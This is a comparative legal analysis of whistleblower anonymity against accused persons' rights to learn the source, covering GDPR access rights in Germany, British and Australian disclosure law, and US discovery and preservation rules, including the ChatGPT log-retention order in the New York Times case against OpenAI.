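Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, the right to a copy of one's personal data must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Those others include the whistleblower, but the GDPR's preamble states that these concerns shouldn't lead an organisation to refuse all information. An employer should therefore look for a partial answer before refusing. Article 15(4) mentions only the copy, so an accused person could argue that it doesn't limit the separate right to learn the source of the data,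 though German courts have weighed the source's privacy anyway.

Article 23 lets the EU and its member states restrict the right of access further, but only through legislation, so a company can't create a restriction through its hotline policy. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate to one of the aims the article lists.

Recital 84 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive says that following up reports and protecting whistleblowers' identities are both aims that can justify restricting data rights under Article 23 of the GDPR. It says countries should, where necessary, restrict accused people's data rights to prevent attempts to hinder reports, obstruct investigations or discover who reported, but only as far and for as long as this requires. Recital 85 makes the same point about police and prosecutors, who handle personal data under a separate directive. Recitals are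 part of a law's preamble and don't restrict anyone's rights by themselves, so an employer still has to rely on a national law or Article 15(4) of the GDPR to withhold information.

Under section 29 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a person has no right of access to the extent that the answer would reveal information that must stay secret, either by law or because of its nature, particularly where a third party has overriding interests.

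### A car maker's files and a tenant's flat

The best-known German case began when a car maker checked an employee's compliance through its whistleblower system, according to World Services Group, a network of professional firms. The car maker, which the law firm Härting identifies as Daimler, said the check had revealed a breach of its rules, and it dismissed the employee. He sued over the dismissal and demanded the data the company held about him, including data from internal investigations.

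In December 2018 the higher labour court of Baden-Württemberg ruled largely in the accused employee's favour. *LAG Baden-Württemberg on the scope of the duty to disclose information*, a summary by the law firm Oppenhoff, explains that German employment law let him inspect his personnel file, which included the investigation file no matter where the company kept it. The GDPR separately entitled him to a copy of his data.

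The court accepted that an employer can have a legitimate interest in protecting a whistleblower, unless the whistleblower knowingly or recklessly gave false information. But the employer has to specify which information needs protection and why, and a general appeal to whistleblowers' anonymity wasn't enough. The court also suggested leaving whistleblowers' identities out of the investigation file from the start, or blacking them out.

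The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment cases, was due to hear the appeal on 2 September 2020. Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitteilung zum Verfahren* (2020) announced that the hearing was cancelled because the parties had settled, so the court did not decide whether employers had to give so much detail.

In February 2022, the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for most other civil cases, upheld a tenant's right to learn who had complained to his landlord about the state of his flat, according to the law firm Loschelder (2022). The court reasoned that people need to know where false or unlawfully shared data came from so that they can correct the problem at its origin. A Bavarian authority set out this reasoning in its pleadings in a later case about an informant, VG Bayreuth's *Auskunftsanspruch hinsichtlich Herkunft der Daten* (2024). The authority also pointed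 out that German law lets public bodies refuse an answer that would endanger their work, an exception that the private defendant in the tenant's case couldn't use.

### The Munich compliance report

A dispute that reached the Federal Labour Court in 2026 resolved some questions that the Daimler settlement had left open. Three whistleblowers had told a company's ombudswoman that a senior executive was intimidating, disrespectful and dishonest. A law firm questioned more than 40 witnesses and wrote a report, which the company used when it asked the authorities for permission to dismiss the executive during her parental leave. She demanded a copy, but the company objected that the report named two of the whistleblowers in about 80 places.

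A Munich labour court ordered the company to give the accused woman a copy of the compliance report. On appeal, the higher labour court refused her the copy but let her inspect the report (LArbG München, *Datenschutzrechtlicher Auskunftsanspruch und Überlassung eines Compliance-Berichts*, 2025). The higher court rejected the company's argument that she was abusing the GDPR to prepare for other lawsuits. The EU Court of Justice had already held in 2023 that a person's motive for requesting their data does not matter, in a case where a patient wanted dental records for a possible claim against the dentist.

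The court refused her request for a copy because Article 15 of the GDPR gives a right to data, not to the document that contains them. A person can have extracts or a whole document only if these are indispensable for exercising GDPR rights, and has to explain why. The court thought she could check what the company had stored about her without reading the investigators' conclusions or what witnesses had said about their own working conditions.

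Her right to inspect the report came from employment law. The company had to black out anything that identified a whistleblower or witness to whom it had promised anonymity, including passages that would let her work out who they were. If it failed to do so, it couldn't use that failure as a reason to withhold the report. The court also refused to suspend the order during a further appeal, reasoning that a company that does its own redaction can prevent the harm it fears. This is reasonable as long as the company redacts well, but a mistake would permanently reveal the name.

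The Federal Labour Court dismissed her appeal on 16 April 2026, according to the law firm Heuking's *No Entitlement to a Copy of a Compliance Report* (2026). The court took a broader view of personal data, which can include opinions about how someone manages people, but agreed that she didn't need the full document. The right to inspect a personnel file includes making some copies at one's own expense, but not copying the entire file.

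### What the 2023 whistleblower law changes

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act, in force since July 2023, gives employers a simpler argument for withholding a whistleblower's identity than Daimler had. Because the Act requires them to keep the identity secret, they can argue that section 29 excludes it from the right of access, with no need to weigh the interests in each case. In the Munich case, the LArbG left open whether this argument is correct.

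Even if it is, the Act would have changed the Daimler outcome only in part, because Daimler could have withheld whatever identified the whistleblower but not the rest of the employee's data. The Act also covers only certain breaches, mainly crimes, some offences punishable by fines, and violations of listed laws. The Munich company argued that its whistleblowers had reported bodily harm, because they said the executive's behaviour had made staff ill. The court held that they had reported bad management, which the Act doesn't cover. Employees who complain about a bullying boss may therefore have to rely on the older and less certain balancing of interests.

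The Act wouldn't change the tenant's case, because a complaint to a landlord about a flat isn't a report about wrongdoing at work.

An automatic exclusion may also conflict with EU law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the EU Court of Justice criticised an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and said a regulator or judge should weigh the interests in each case. A rule protecting whistleblowers has a stronger basis because, under the Directive's preamble, countries should adopt one, but only to the extent necessary. An accused person could therefore argue that German law has to leave some room for exceptional cases.

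### What regulators advise

Authorities receive access requests too. In the VG Bayreuth case, an informant had told a Bavarian authority that an online shop was selling uncertified accessories for medical devices, namely stickers and fixings for glucose sensors. The shop's owner changed her advertising to present the products as merely decorative, and the authority closed its case. She then asked who had reported her. The authority sent her the informant's email with the name, company and contact details blacked out.

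The accused woman argued that the informant hadn't asked for confidentiality and could have written anonymously. The authority replied that people who sign a letter to a regulator don't thereby agree to let the accused learn who they are. In January 2024 the administrative court in Bayreuth protected the individual's name but ordered the authority to name the company in the email, since companies don't have the same privacy rights. Withholding only the individual's name offers little protection to someone who writes from a company with two employees.

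The authority relied on guidance from Bavaria's data protection commissioner for public bodies. Under this guidance, an informant's interest in secrecy generally outweighs the accused person's interest in learning the informant's name, but the accused should usually get the name if the allegations were baseless, grossly untrue or defamatory. BayLfD (2026) also lists a short guide by the commissioner to redacting documents.

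The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar position. In its whistleblowing guidelines, it advises institutions to remove details of whistleblowers and witnesses from documents before an accused person sees them, with exceptions for cases such as a malicious false report.

German regulators' 2018 joint guidance on hotlines was less favourable to whistleblowers. The Munich executive argued that it ruled out permanent secrecy about sources and that Article 14 required her employer to name them once the investigation ended. The court decided the case without addressing that argument. The guidance predates both the Directive and the German Act, so it is a weak basis for demanding the name of a whistleblower whom the Act protects.

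### One request from receipt to reply

Suppose the manager who altered the pressure test works for the pump manufacturer's German subsidiary and emails human resources to ask for all data about them and where the data came from. The company has one month to answer. If the request is complex, it can take two more months, but it must explain the delay within the first month.

The company has to search for data about the manager in the hotline report, the investigator's notes, interview records, emails and anything the hotline vendor stores for it. If the engineer didn't give a name, the company may have none to disclose. The word "available" suggests that the company doesn't have to investigate who the source is.

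The company next decides what to leave out. The report might contain the sentence "I exported the original spreadsheet that evening, before he replaced it." Removing the engineer's name doesn't help if the manager remembers who was working late. The company could instead write that, according to a report, the manager replaced a genuine test result with a false one. A faithful extract can satisfy Article 15 and hides the engineer's writing style, but it must include all the manager's data that the company isn't entitled to withhold.

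This still may not protect the engineer, because only three people saw the result. While it investigates, the company could avoid saying which test the report concerns. But before dismissing the manager, it will have to explain the accusation in enough detail for the manager to answer.

The company's reply must explain any refusal and tell the manager about the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. The Baden-Württemberg ruling suggests the reasons should be specific, but an explanation such as "this paragraph describes the writer's shift" would reveal part of what the company is trying to hide.

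The company may not be able to refuse the whole request just because the manager only wants to find the whistleblower. In March 2026 the EU Court of Justice held in *Brillen Rottler* that an organisation can reject even a first request as "excessive", but that this exception is narrow (Loschelder, 2026). The case concerned someone accused of making requests in order to claim compensation. Wanting to know the source is harder to call abusive, since Article 15 expressly covers it. Also in March 2026, the EU was discussing changes to the right of access as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus (Loschelder, 2026, earlier newsletter).

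If the manager complains to the data protection authority, the authority can demand the full file and order the company to disclose more to the manager. The manager can also go straight to a labour court. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that withholds information to protect someone else must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The engineer's name could therefore reach a regulator or judge even if the manager never learns it.

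The company can't avoid legal risk by disclosing everything. Unlawfully withholding the manager's data and unlawfully revealing the engineer's can both lead to GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the accused needs the name

The Munich executive said that the company had used the allegations to refuse her part-time work, withhold shares and transfer her to lesser jobs, and had quoted the report whenever this suited it. She also claimed to have evidence that her boss and two unhappy employees had submitted the complaints together. If that was her defence, she needed to know who had complained as well as what they had said.

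The company feared that she would retaliate. She regarded some of the statements as defamatory, and if she got her old job back, she might again manage people who had spoken against her. She replied that she no longer supervised her former staff and had a right to challenge provable lies.

Server records might clear an innocent pump manager without the engineer's name. But they can't show whether the engineer lied or made an honest mistake, and under the German rulings the right to the name can depend on that. Someone who already knows the engineer's identity, such as a judge, is better placed to decide.

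A manager who can't get the whistleblower's name from the company could also report the false accusation to the police as a crime by an unknown person. If investigators then get the name from the company, the manager's lawyer can ask to see the investigation file, although prosecutors can refuse if someone else's interests outweigh the manager's.

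## Court orders and statutory protection in Britain and Australia

Britain left the European Union before member states had to put the Whistleblower Directive into law, so British employers have no equivalent of its duty to keep a whistleblower's identity secret. When someone asks a British court to order disclosure of the name, the judge mostly weighs one public interest against another. An Australian statute makes it a crime to reveal the identities of many corporate whistleblowers and forbids courts to require their names, with two exceptions.

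### What British whistleblowing law leaves out

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 created the British claim for unfair dismissal over whistleblowing. It also lets workers claim compensation for a "detriment" short of dismissal, such as a demotion. The Act doesn't require anyone to keep a whistleblower's name secret. A worker whose manager revealed their name out of spite could argue that this was a detriment. That argument would probably fail against a company that revealed the name under a court order, because the company acted on the order and not because of the report.

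The worker may have some right to confidentiality under a contract, data protection law or the judge-made duty of confidence. None of these stops a court from ordering disclosure.

Regulators have stricter duties. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime for staff of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, to disclose confidential information from their work except for permitted purposes, such as criminal proceedings. The FCA tells whistleblowers that it protects their identities but may be legally required to disclose them, for example by a court, which is about as much as a British regulator can honestly promise.

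Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 explicitly extended whistleblower protection, from April 2026, to reports of sexual harassment, but it didn't add a duty to keep whistleblowers' identities secret. Campaigners have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, which could set standards for how employers handle reports. Even then, a judge could still order an employer to reveal a name unless Parliament also limited the courts' powers.

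### Orders to name a wrongdoer

In England, someone who wants to take action against an unknown wrongdoer can ask for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which makes a third party name the wrongdoer even if the third party is innocent. The order is named after a drug company that wanted to identify importers who were infringing its patent. The customs authorities knew who the importers were, and in 1973 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered the authorities to tell the company.

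The applicant has to show that

1. someone has, at least arguably, committed a legal wrong;
2. the applicant needs the information to seek redress; and
3. the third party was mixed up in the wrong, rather than merely witnessing it, and probably has the information.

The judge can still refuse to order disclosure. In a 2012 case about resold rugby tickets, the UK Supreme Court held that such an order must be necessary and proportionate. Judges consider how strong the applicant's case is, whether the information is available elsewhere, how confidential it is and whether disclosure would expose innocent people.

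The first condition protects many whistleblowers, because an honest report to the right person usually isn't a legal wrong. If an engineer reports to the company that a manager altered a pressure test, the manager can sue for defamation, but the engineer would normally have a defence unless they acted out of malice. The manager would find it hard to get evidence of malice without knowing who wrote the report. An engineer who sends company documents to a journalist has less protection, because the company can argue that the leak was a breach of confidence.

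In *British Steel v Granada* (1980), the House of Lords ordered Granada, a television company, to name the people who had supplied it with leaked British Steel documents. Granada had broadcast a programme based on the documents, and British Steel asked only for the names. The next year Parliament gave journalists' sources some protection. A court now can't require disclosure unless it is necessary in the interests of justice, for national security, or to prevent disorder or crime.

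British judges initially read "the interests of justice" broadly. In 1990 the House of Lords upheld an order requiring William Goodwin, a trainee journalist, to reveal who had given him a company's confidential financial information. One judge reasoned that the phrase could cover an employer's wish to identify and dismiss a disloyal employee. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that the order had violated Goodwin's freedom of expression.

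Canadian courts make similar orders, and one required Metrolinx, a public transport agency in Ontario, to identify a complainant who had emailed its executives accusing someone of fraud, racketeering and embezzlement. Carolino reported in *Ontario Superior Court makes Metrolinx disclose anonymous complainant's identity* (2024) that Metrolinx relied on its confidentiality and privacy policies, but the court decided that the benefits of finding the truth outweighed the complainant's privacy. According to DLA Piper's *Ontario court ordered disclosure of whistleblowers identity* (2024), the court found that the policy hadn't promised the complainant confidentiality. The court also distinguished a member of the public from an employee seeking whistleblower protection, so the engineer would have a better argument than this complainant.

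### A charity's informant

The leading British case on protecting informants began with a false accusation. On 13 December 1973, someone told the NSPCC, a charity that protects children, that a mother had been beating her 14-month-old daughter for six weeks. An inspector visited that evening. The family doctor examined the girl and found nothing wrong. The mother, whose health suffered from the shock, sued the charity for failing to check the complaint properly and demanded the informant's name.

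In *D v National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children*, Diplock, Hailsham and colleagues (1977) ruled for the charity, but not because of the confidentiality its leaflets had promised informants. Lord Diplock wrote that a private promise of confidentiality must yield to the public interest in courts learning the truth, unless a more important public interest requires secrecy.

He found one by comparing the charity's informants with police informers. English courts had long refused to reveal police informers in civil cases because people would otherwise stop giving information. They made an exception only when the name could help show that a criminal defendant was innocent. The US Supreme Court shared that concern in *Roviaro*. The House of Lords had already extended this protection, now called public interest immunity, to people who informed the gambling regulator. Lord Diplock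 thought protecting children mattered at least as much.

It also mattered that Parliament had let the NSPCC, like the police and local authorities, bring court proceedings to protect children. A private company's hotline has no such role. Lord Diplock declined to rule that courts must weigh secrecy against disclosure whenever a party can point to some public interest, so it would not be enough for the pump manufacturer to argue that hotlines are good for society.

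Lord Hailsham acknowledged that the result would protect malicious informants along with honest ones. A later judgment, quoted on the family-law blog suesspiciousminds, calls this "the necessary price to be paid". In practice, most of the burden falls on people who are falsely accused, like the mother in this case, who never learned the informant's name.

The immunity is weaker when the informant's own account is the evidence. In the UK Supreme Court case *In the matter of A (A Child)* (2012), a young woman known as X accused a child's father of abusing her. The trial judge kept her allegations secret because disclosing them would damage her health too much. According to the legal publisher Family Law, the Supreme Court ordered disclosure to everyone involved in the case, holding that their right to a fair trial overrode her privacy.

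### The bank employees who suspected a customer

*Shah v HSBC* concerned people who had reported suspicions at work. Jayesh Shah and his wife asked HSBC's private bank to make four transfers in 2006 and 2007. Bank staff suspected money laundering and reported it to the Serious Organised Crime Agency, and three of the transfers were delayed as a result. The fourth, for $7,282.50, never went through. The couple said that its intended recipient, a former employee, told police in Zimbabwe that Shah was suspected of money laundering, and that the authorities there then froze large investments. The couple sued the bank for more than $300 million.

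The bank had to prove that its suspicion was genuine. It disclosed its internal reports but blacked out every employee's name except that of Michael Wigley, who ran its money-laundering reporting office. The couple wanted to know who had first suspected them.

Coulson (2011), in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*, held that the names were relevant. Wigley had formed his own view, but he had acted on reports from other staff, one of whom might have invented a suspicion. The judge noted that a bank employee had apparently asked Shah for a $1.5 million loan and been refused.

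The judge also held that public interest immunity covered the employees. Shah's lawyer argued that they differed from police informers because the law required them to report. The judge thought this duty strengthened the case for protecting them, since it would be illogical to protect volunteers, some of whom inform for money, but not people who could face prosecution for staying silent. He also thought that an employee who expected to be identified might decide not to report a borderline case.

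In an ordinary civil case, he said, confidentiality would usually prevail. But nobody was suggesting that the couple were money launderers or would harm the staff, and the couple probably already knew some of the names. He therefore ordered the bank to give each employee a code, such as "Compliance 7". The codes would show whether many people had shared the suspicion or one person had written all the important reports, in which case the couple could ask for that person's name.

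In October 2011 the Court of Appeal found a simpler reason to keep the names secret. English rules on "standard disclosure" cover documents that a party relies on, or that help or harm either side's case. According to HSF Kramer's *Relevance not sufficient for standard disclosure* (2011), the court thought the names were "at best something that might lead to a train of inquiry", which wasn't enough. A party can also black out the parts of a document that fail this test, provided the rest isn't misleading.

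The Court of Appeal therefore didn't decide whether public interest immunity applied. CMS's *Redaction Of Bank Employees' Names Preserved In Shah v HSBC* (2011) notes that a genuine allegation of bad faith against a particular employee could have made the name disclosable. According to RPC's *If at first you don't succeed, give up* (2011), the couple had tried to make such an allegation, but dropped it after the bank disclosed phone transcripts that rebutted it, and then tried to allege a conspiracy instead. The High Court dismissed their claim on 16 May 2012 (Supperstone, 2012, *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*).

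Simonova argues in *Identity Protection or Not for Employees Reporting Money Laundering* that the appeal ruling undermined the assumption that such employees have public interest protection. The criticism is fair, because bank staff have to decide whether to report long before anyone knows what a customer will later allege. But the ruling also helps whistleblowers who could never claim immunity. If the worker injured by a faulty pump sued in England, the manufacturer could disclose the engineer's report with the name removed and argue that the report proves what the company knew, regardless of who wrote it.

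An employer that withholds names may find its own case harder to prove. One of the appeal judges said a bank in this position "must live with the consequences", according to Clifford Chance's *Suspicious minds* (2011). The rules have also changed since *Shah*, and judges in the main commercial courts can now order wider disclosure in exceptional cases, including documents that might merely lead to a useful line of inquiry.

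### Australia's offence of revealing a whistleblower

Part 9.4AAA of Australia's Corporations Act applies to all companies. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019* rewrote much of it, and the new rules took effect that July.

The whistleblower provisions of Australia's Corporations Act protect current and former employees, officers and suppliers, among others, who have reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct or a danger to the public. Whistleblowers can report anonymously, but they must report to a recipient the Act recognises. The main ones are two financial regulators, ASIC and APRA, the company's officers, senior managers and auditors, and anyone the company has authorised to receive reports, which would normally include a hotline vendor. The Act generally doesn't protect reports of personal work grievances, such as a conflict with a colleague.

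Section 1317AAE makes it an offence to reveal the whistleblower's identity, or information likely to lead to it, if the person revealing it got that information directly or indirectly because of the report. The 2019 Act set a maximum sentence of six months in prison, and courts can also impose civil penalties. Someone who holds the information may pass it to

- ASIC, APRA or the Australian Federal Police;
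- a lawyer, to get advice about these whistleblower rules;
- anyone the regulations name; or
- anyone else, if the whistleblower consents.

ASIC, APRA and the police can then share the whistleblower's identity with other Australian public authorities to help those authorities do their work. They don't need the whistleblower's consent, so several agencies can hold the name of someone who reported to only one regulator.

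The Act deals with investigations more practically than the EU Directive does. An investigator may reveal facts that could identify the whistleblower, though not the identity itself, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate and the investigator takes all reasonable steps to reduce the risk of identification. An investigator might therefore lawfully show the manager the altered test result, but probably not the engineer's own copy of the spreadsheet if the company had another copy.

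A current lawsuit may clarify how courts apply the offence. A volunteer at ice-skating competitions alleges that, after he made three reports in June 2025, Ice Skating Australia harmed him by wrongly disclosing his confidential information to a third party, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Federal Court lets alleged whistleblower's claim proceed against Ice Skating Australia*. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claim without a trial, deciding only that it had a reasonable prospect of success (Neskovcin, 2026).

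### The limit on Australian courts

Under section 1317AG, nobody "is to be required" to give a court or tribunal a protected whistleblower's identity, or a document likely to reveal it. The two exceptions are where disclosure is necessary to give effect to Part 9.4AAA, for instance when a whistleblower sues over retaliation, and where the court "thinks it necessary in the interests of justice". A July 2025 version of the Corporations Act still contains both this section and the offence (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

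The section protects reports to private companies, which public interest immunity does not. An employer, a hotline vendor or the whistleblower can rely on it without showing that the company performs a public function. Anyone seeking the whistleblower's name has to persuade the court that an exception applies.

The second exception could still be wide, because Australian courts seem to have said little about what it means, and Goodwin's case shows how broadly judges can read nearly identical words. The word "necessary" should at least rule out disclosure to a litigant who would merely find the name useful.

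The closest major ruling concerned a regulator and relied on public interest immunity instead. *ASIC wins whistleblower case* (Taylor, 2008) reported that in July 2007 P Dawson Nominees, which was suing the construction company Multiplex, subpoenaed documents from ASIC. ASIC objected to protect its sources, and the full Federal Court ruled in its favour. According to Mondaq's *Regulator's sources protected from disclosure*, the court put far less emphasis on confidentiality than the judge in an earlier case, who had treated it as essential to immunity. The ruling helps someone who reports to ASIC, but an employer would need to rely on section 1317AG.

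### One unfair dismissal claim in each country

A pump manufacturer has dismissed a manager for altering a pressure test. The manager claims unfair dismissal and asks the tribunal to order the company to reveal who reported the alteration.

In Britain, an employment tribunal would mainly ask whether the company genuinely believed the manager was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated properly. It wouldn't need to decide whether the manager altered the test. Under British case law, an employer may sometimes rely on an informant it doesn't name, but it is expected to look for supporting evidence and ask whether the informant had a grudge.

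The tribunal can order disclosure if it is necessary to decide the case fairly. The House of Lords held in *Science Research Council v Nassé* (1979) that confidentiality alone doesn't prevent this, but that the tribunal should first read the document and consider whether a redacted copy would be enough. If the company's server records show that the manager changed the result, the tribunal could well refuse to order disclosure of the name. If the manager has evidence that the engineer forged the spreadsheet out of spite, the name becomes much harder to withhold. The company could also name the engineer without an order, and the Public Interest Disclosure Act has no general rule against that.

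Workplace Law's *Privileged* explains that Australia's Fair Work Commission can require an employer to produce documents about a dismissal. It describes a case in which the Commission refused employees access to investigation documents. But in October 2025, in *Mr James Crafti v Cohealth Limited*, Farouque (2025) ordered an employer to produce documents despite its claim of legal privilege.

The Fair Work Commission can also restrict the publication of names. In a dismissal case that began in 2023, an employer asked it to conceal the identity of a person called AB, along with recordings of interviews with AB and eight others. AB was not going to give evidence and did not want to be involved.

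If the engineer's report qualified under Part 9.4AAA, the company could use section 1317AG to resist the manager's request. It would also risk committing an offence by volunteering the engineer's name. The manager would have to show that the interests of justice made disclosure necessary.

That may be easier than it sounds, because the Commission generally decides for itself whether the misconduct happened. If the server records are missing and the case depends on the engineer's account, the Commission has more reason than a British tribunal to want the engineer's evidence. The company might have to choose between getting the engineer's consent, asking the Commission to order disclosure, and defending the dismissal without its best witness.

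The outcome could also depend on whom the engineer told. A report to a senior manager or the authorised hotline would qualify for protection, but a report only to a team leader probably wouldn't, and the Commission could then order disclosure without applying section 1317AG.

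## When no stored record names the reporter

An organisation can try to avoid demands for a whistleblower's name by never recording it. American law largely accepts that nobody can make it hand over a document that doesn't exist. But a court can stop the organisation from deleting records it already has, and lawyers can ask people what they remember.

### Requests for records that don't exist

Rule 34, the federal rule on document requests, covers only existing material. In *Musket Corporation v. Star Fuel of Oklahoma LLC et al* (2012), a dispute over a request for an index of emails, the federal court in western Oklahoma quoted the leading treatise for the rule that a court can't require a document that is "no longer in existence" or "yet to be prepared". A Tennessee court applied the same principle in an antitrust case, according to K&L Gates' *Watson Carpet & Floor Covering, Inc. v. Mohawk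 Ind., Inc* (2013). It refused to make the defendant extract old data from its archives to produce sales reports the plaintiff wanted.

Suppose the pump manufacturer's hotline vendor runs a web form that records no internet addresses, and the engineer leaves no name. The vendor can truthfully answer a subpoena by saying it has nothing that identifies the engineer, and it doesn't have to investigate. If the vendor keeps an address log but has never matched the addresses to people, it still doesn't have to prepare a list of names. But the log exists, so the injured worker's lawyers can subpoena it and try to match the addresses themselves.

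A company must look for records before saying it has none. In *Rapalo v. Lopez, et al* (2014), a federal court in California required a party that said it had no records to give enough detail for the judge to tell whether it had made a reasonable inquiry. The other side needs some evidence to dispute such a claim. Sidley's *Weisman v. Barnes Jewish Hospital* describes a 2022 case in which the judge held that a "mere belief" that more documents existed wasn't enough, but still made the defendants confirm in writing that they had searched everything they controlled.

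Other discovery rules cover what people know as well as stored records. The manufacturer must answer written questions from the worker's lawyers with the information available to it, including what its managers remember. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also require each side to name, without waiting for a request, anyone with relevant information whom it may use to support its case. A manufacturer that plans to call the engineer as a witness therefore has to name the engineer, even if its hotline never recorded the name.

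### The duty to stop deleting

A company can lawfully delete records on a schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit. It then has a duty to preserve relevant material and must suspend routine deletion of it, which lawyers call a litigation hold. A report that a pump could injure someone may itself be such a reason, so the duty might begin the day the engineer's report arrives. The hotline vendor usually has no such duty of its own until it receives a subpoena, but the manufacturer must stop it from deleting data that the manufacturer controls.

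Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic records. As Grimm (2015) explains, the rule doesn't create the preservation duty, which comes from earlier court decisions. A judge can impose sanctions only after finding that

1. the party should have kept the information because it expected litigation;
2. it failed to take reasonable steps to do so; and
3. nobody can restore the information or replace it through further discovery.

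If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to cure the harm, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the missing log. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost it, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the committee that drafted the rule wanted to end inconsistencies between courts and stop judges from relying on their inherent powers instead.

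A vendor that has deleted address logs every week for years has probably done nothing wrong if no lawsuit was expected. Starting to delete them after a pump injures a worker is much riskier. A manager who erases the log to protect the engineer still intends to keep it from the worker's lawyers, so a good motive may not help. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime.

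Under the third finding, the log is replaceable if the lawyers can learn who reported by questioning witnesses. The manufacturer may then escape sanctions, but the engineer is still identified.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can also order a company to keep records it has promised users it will delete. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations users wanted deleted.

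In May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, any conversation logs it would normally have erased from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

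OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. The order also didn't affect businesses with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers.

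OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It also had to continue saving the output of certain accounts.

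Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs.

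In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May order and, as a result, had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million. They want the judge to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying of their articles. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their content when it already had tools to do so. OpenAI has said its limits on sharing logs are meant to protect users' privacy, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

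A court can stop a hotline from deleting its address log after 30 days, as with an ordinary ChatGPT account. A hotline that never records addresses is more like a Zero Data Retention customer, but a court might still order it to start keeping data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in Los Angeles ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to keep data about its visitors' requests, which passed through its servers' memory but had deliberately not been logged. The court reasoned that the data already existed, however briefly, although it let the site mask the visitors' addresses. An order like this couldn't recover the address behind the engineer's original report, but it might make the hotline record the engineer's next visit to read an investigator's reply.

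### Questions under oath

A manager asked in a deposition who sent the report may have only a suspicion. The manager's lawyer may object that the answer would be guesswork. The objection might keep the answer from the jury, but the manager usually still has to answer, because discovery covers more than the evidence a jury can hear.

When a litigant asks to question a company itself, the company must choose a witness and prepare them to testify about what it knows, so it also can't avoid questions by sending someone who knows nothing. In the copyright case, Wang ordered OpenAI to let the publishers question its witness Vincent Monaco a second time. According to the News Plaintiffs, she found that OpenAI had prepared him badly and had wrongly stopped him from answering relevant questions.

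The lawyers can also ask the engineer directly. A witness may refuse to answer only to protect a privilege, obey a limit the court has already set, or ask the judge to stop or restrict an abusive deposition, so irrelevance alone isn't enough. An engineer who expects the question should therefore ask for a protective order beforehand, arguing that the case doesn't need the name or that only the opposing lawyers should hear it.

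The available privileges are fairly narrow. Attorney-client privilege covers what the engineer told a lawyer, but not whether the engineer used the hotline. The government can assert the informer's privilege over a report to an agency. An engineer who copied files without permission might be able to invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but fear of dismissal isn't a ground for invoking it.

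Refusing to answer can still identify the reporter. If two of the three engineers who saw the altered test truthfully deny sending the report and the third declines to answer, the manufacturer will know whom to suspect.

Lying is much worse, because a deliberate false statement under oath about something material to the case is perjury, punishable by up to five years in federal prison. Saying "I don't remember" is also perjury if the witness does remember. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that an evasive answer isn't perjury if it is literally true, but a competent lawyer will ask again more precisely. A false denial could also ruin a later retaliation claim, because the engineer would have to admit lying under oath.

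A manager can ask the same question in an ordinary meeting. The engineer isn't under oath, so a lie isn't perjury, but the company may treat it as misconduct. The engineer may have a legal argument that punishing them for refusing to answer is retaliation. Declining to answer and calling a lawyer would usually be safer than lying.

### Proving that the employer knew

To win a retaliation claim, whistleblowers generally have to identify themselves and prove that the employer punished them because of a protected report. That includes showing that the employer knew or suspected who they were. The Labor Department's rules for claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly require this. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe Co.* (1994), which concerned a complaint to safety inspectors, the Eighth Circuit likewise held that an employer's suspicion was enough.

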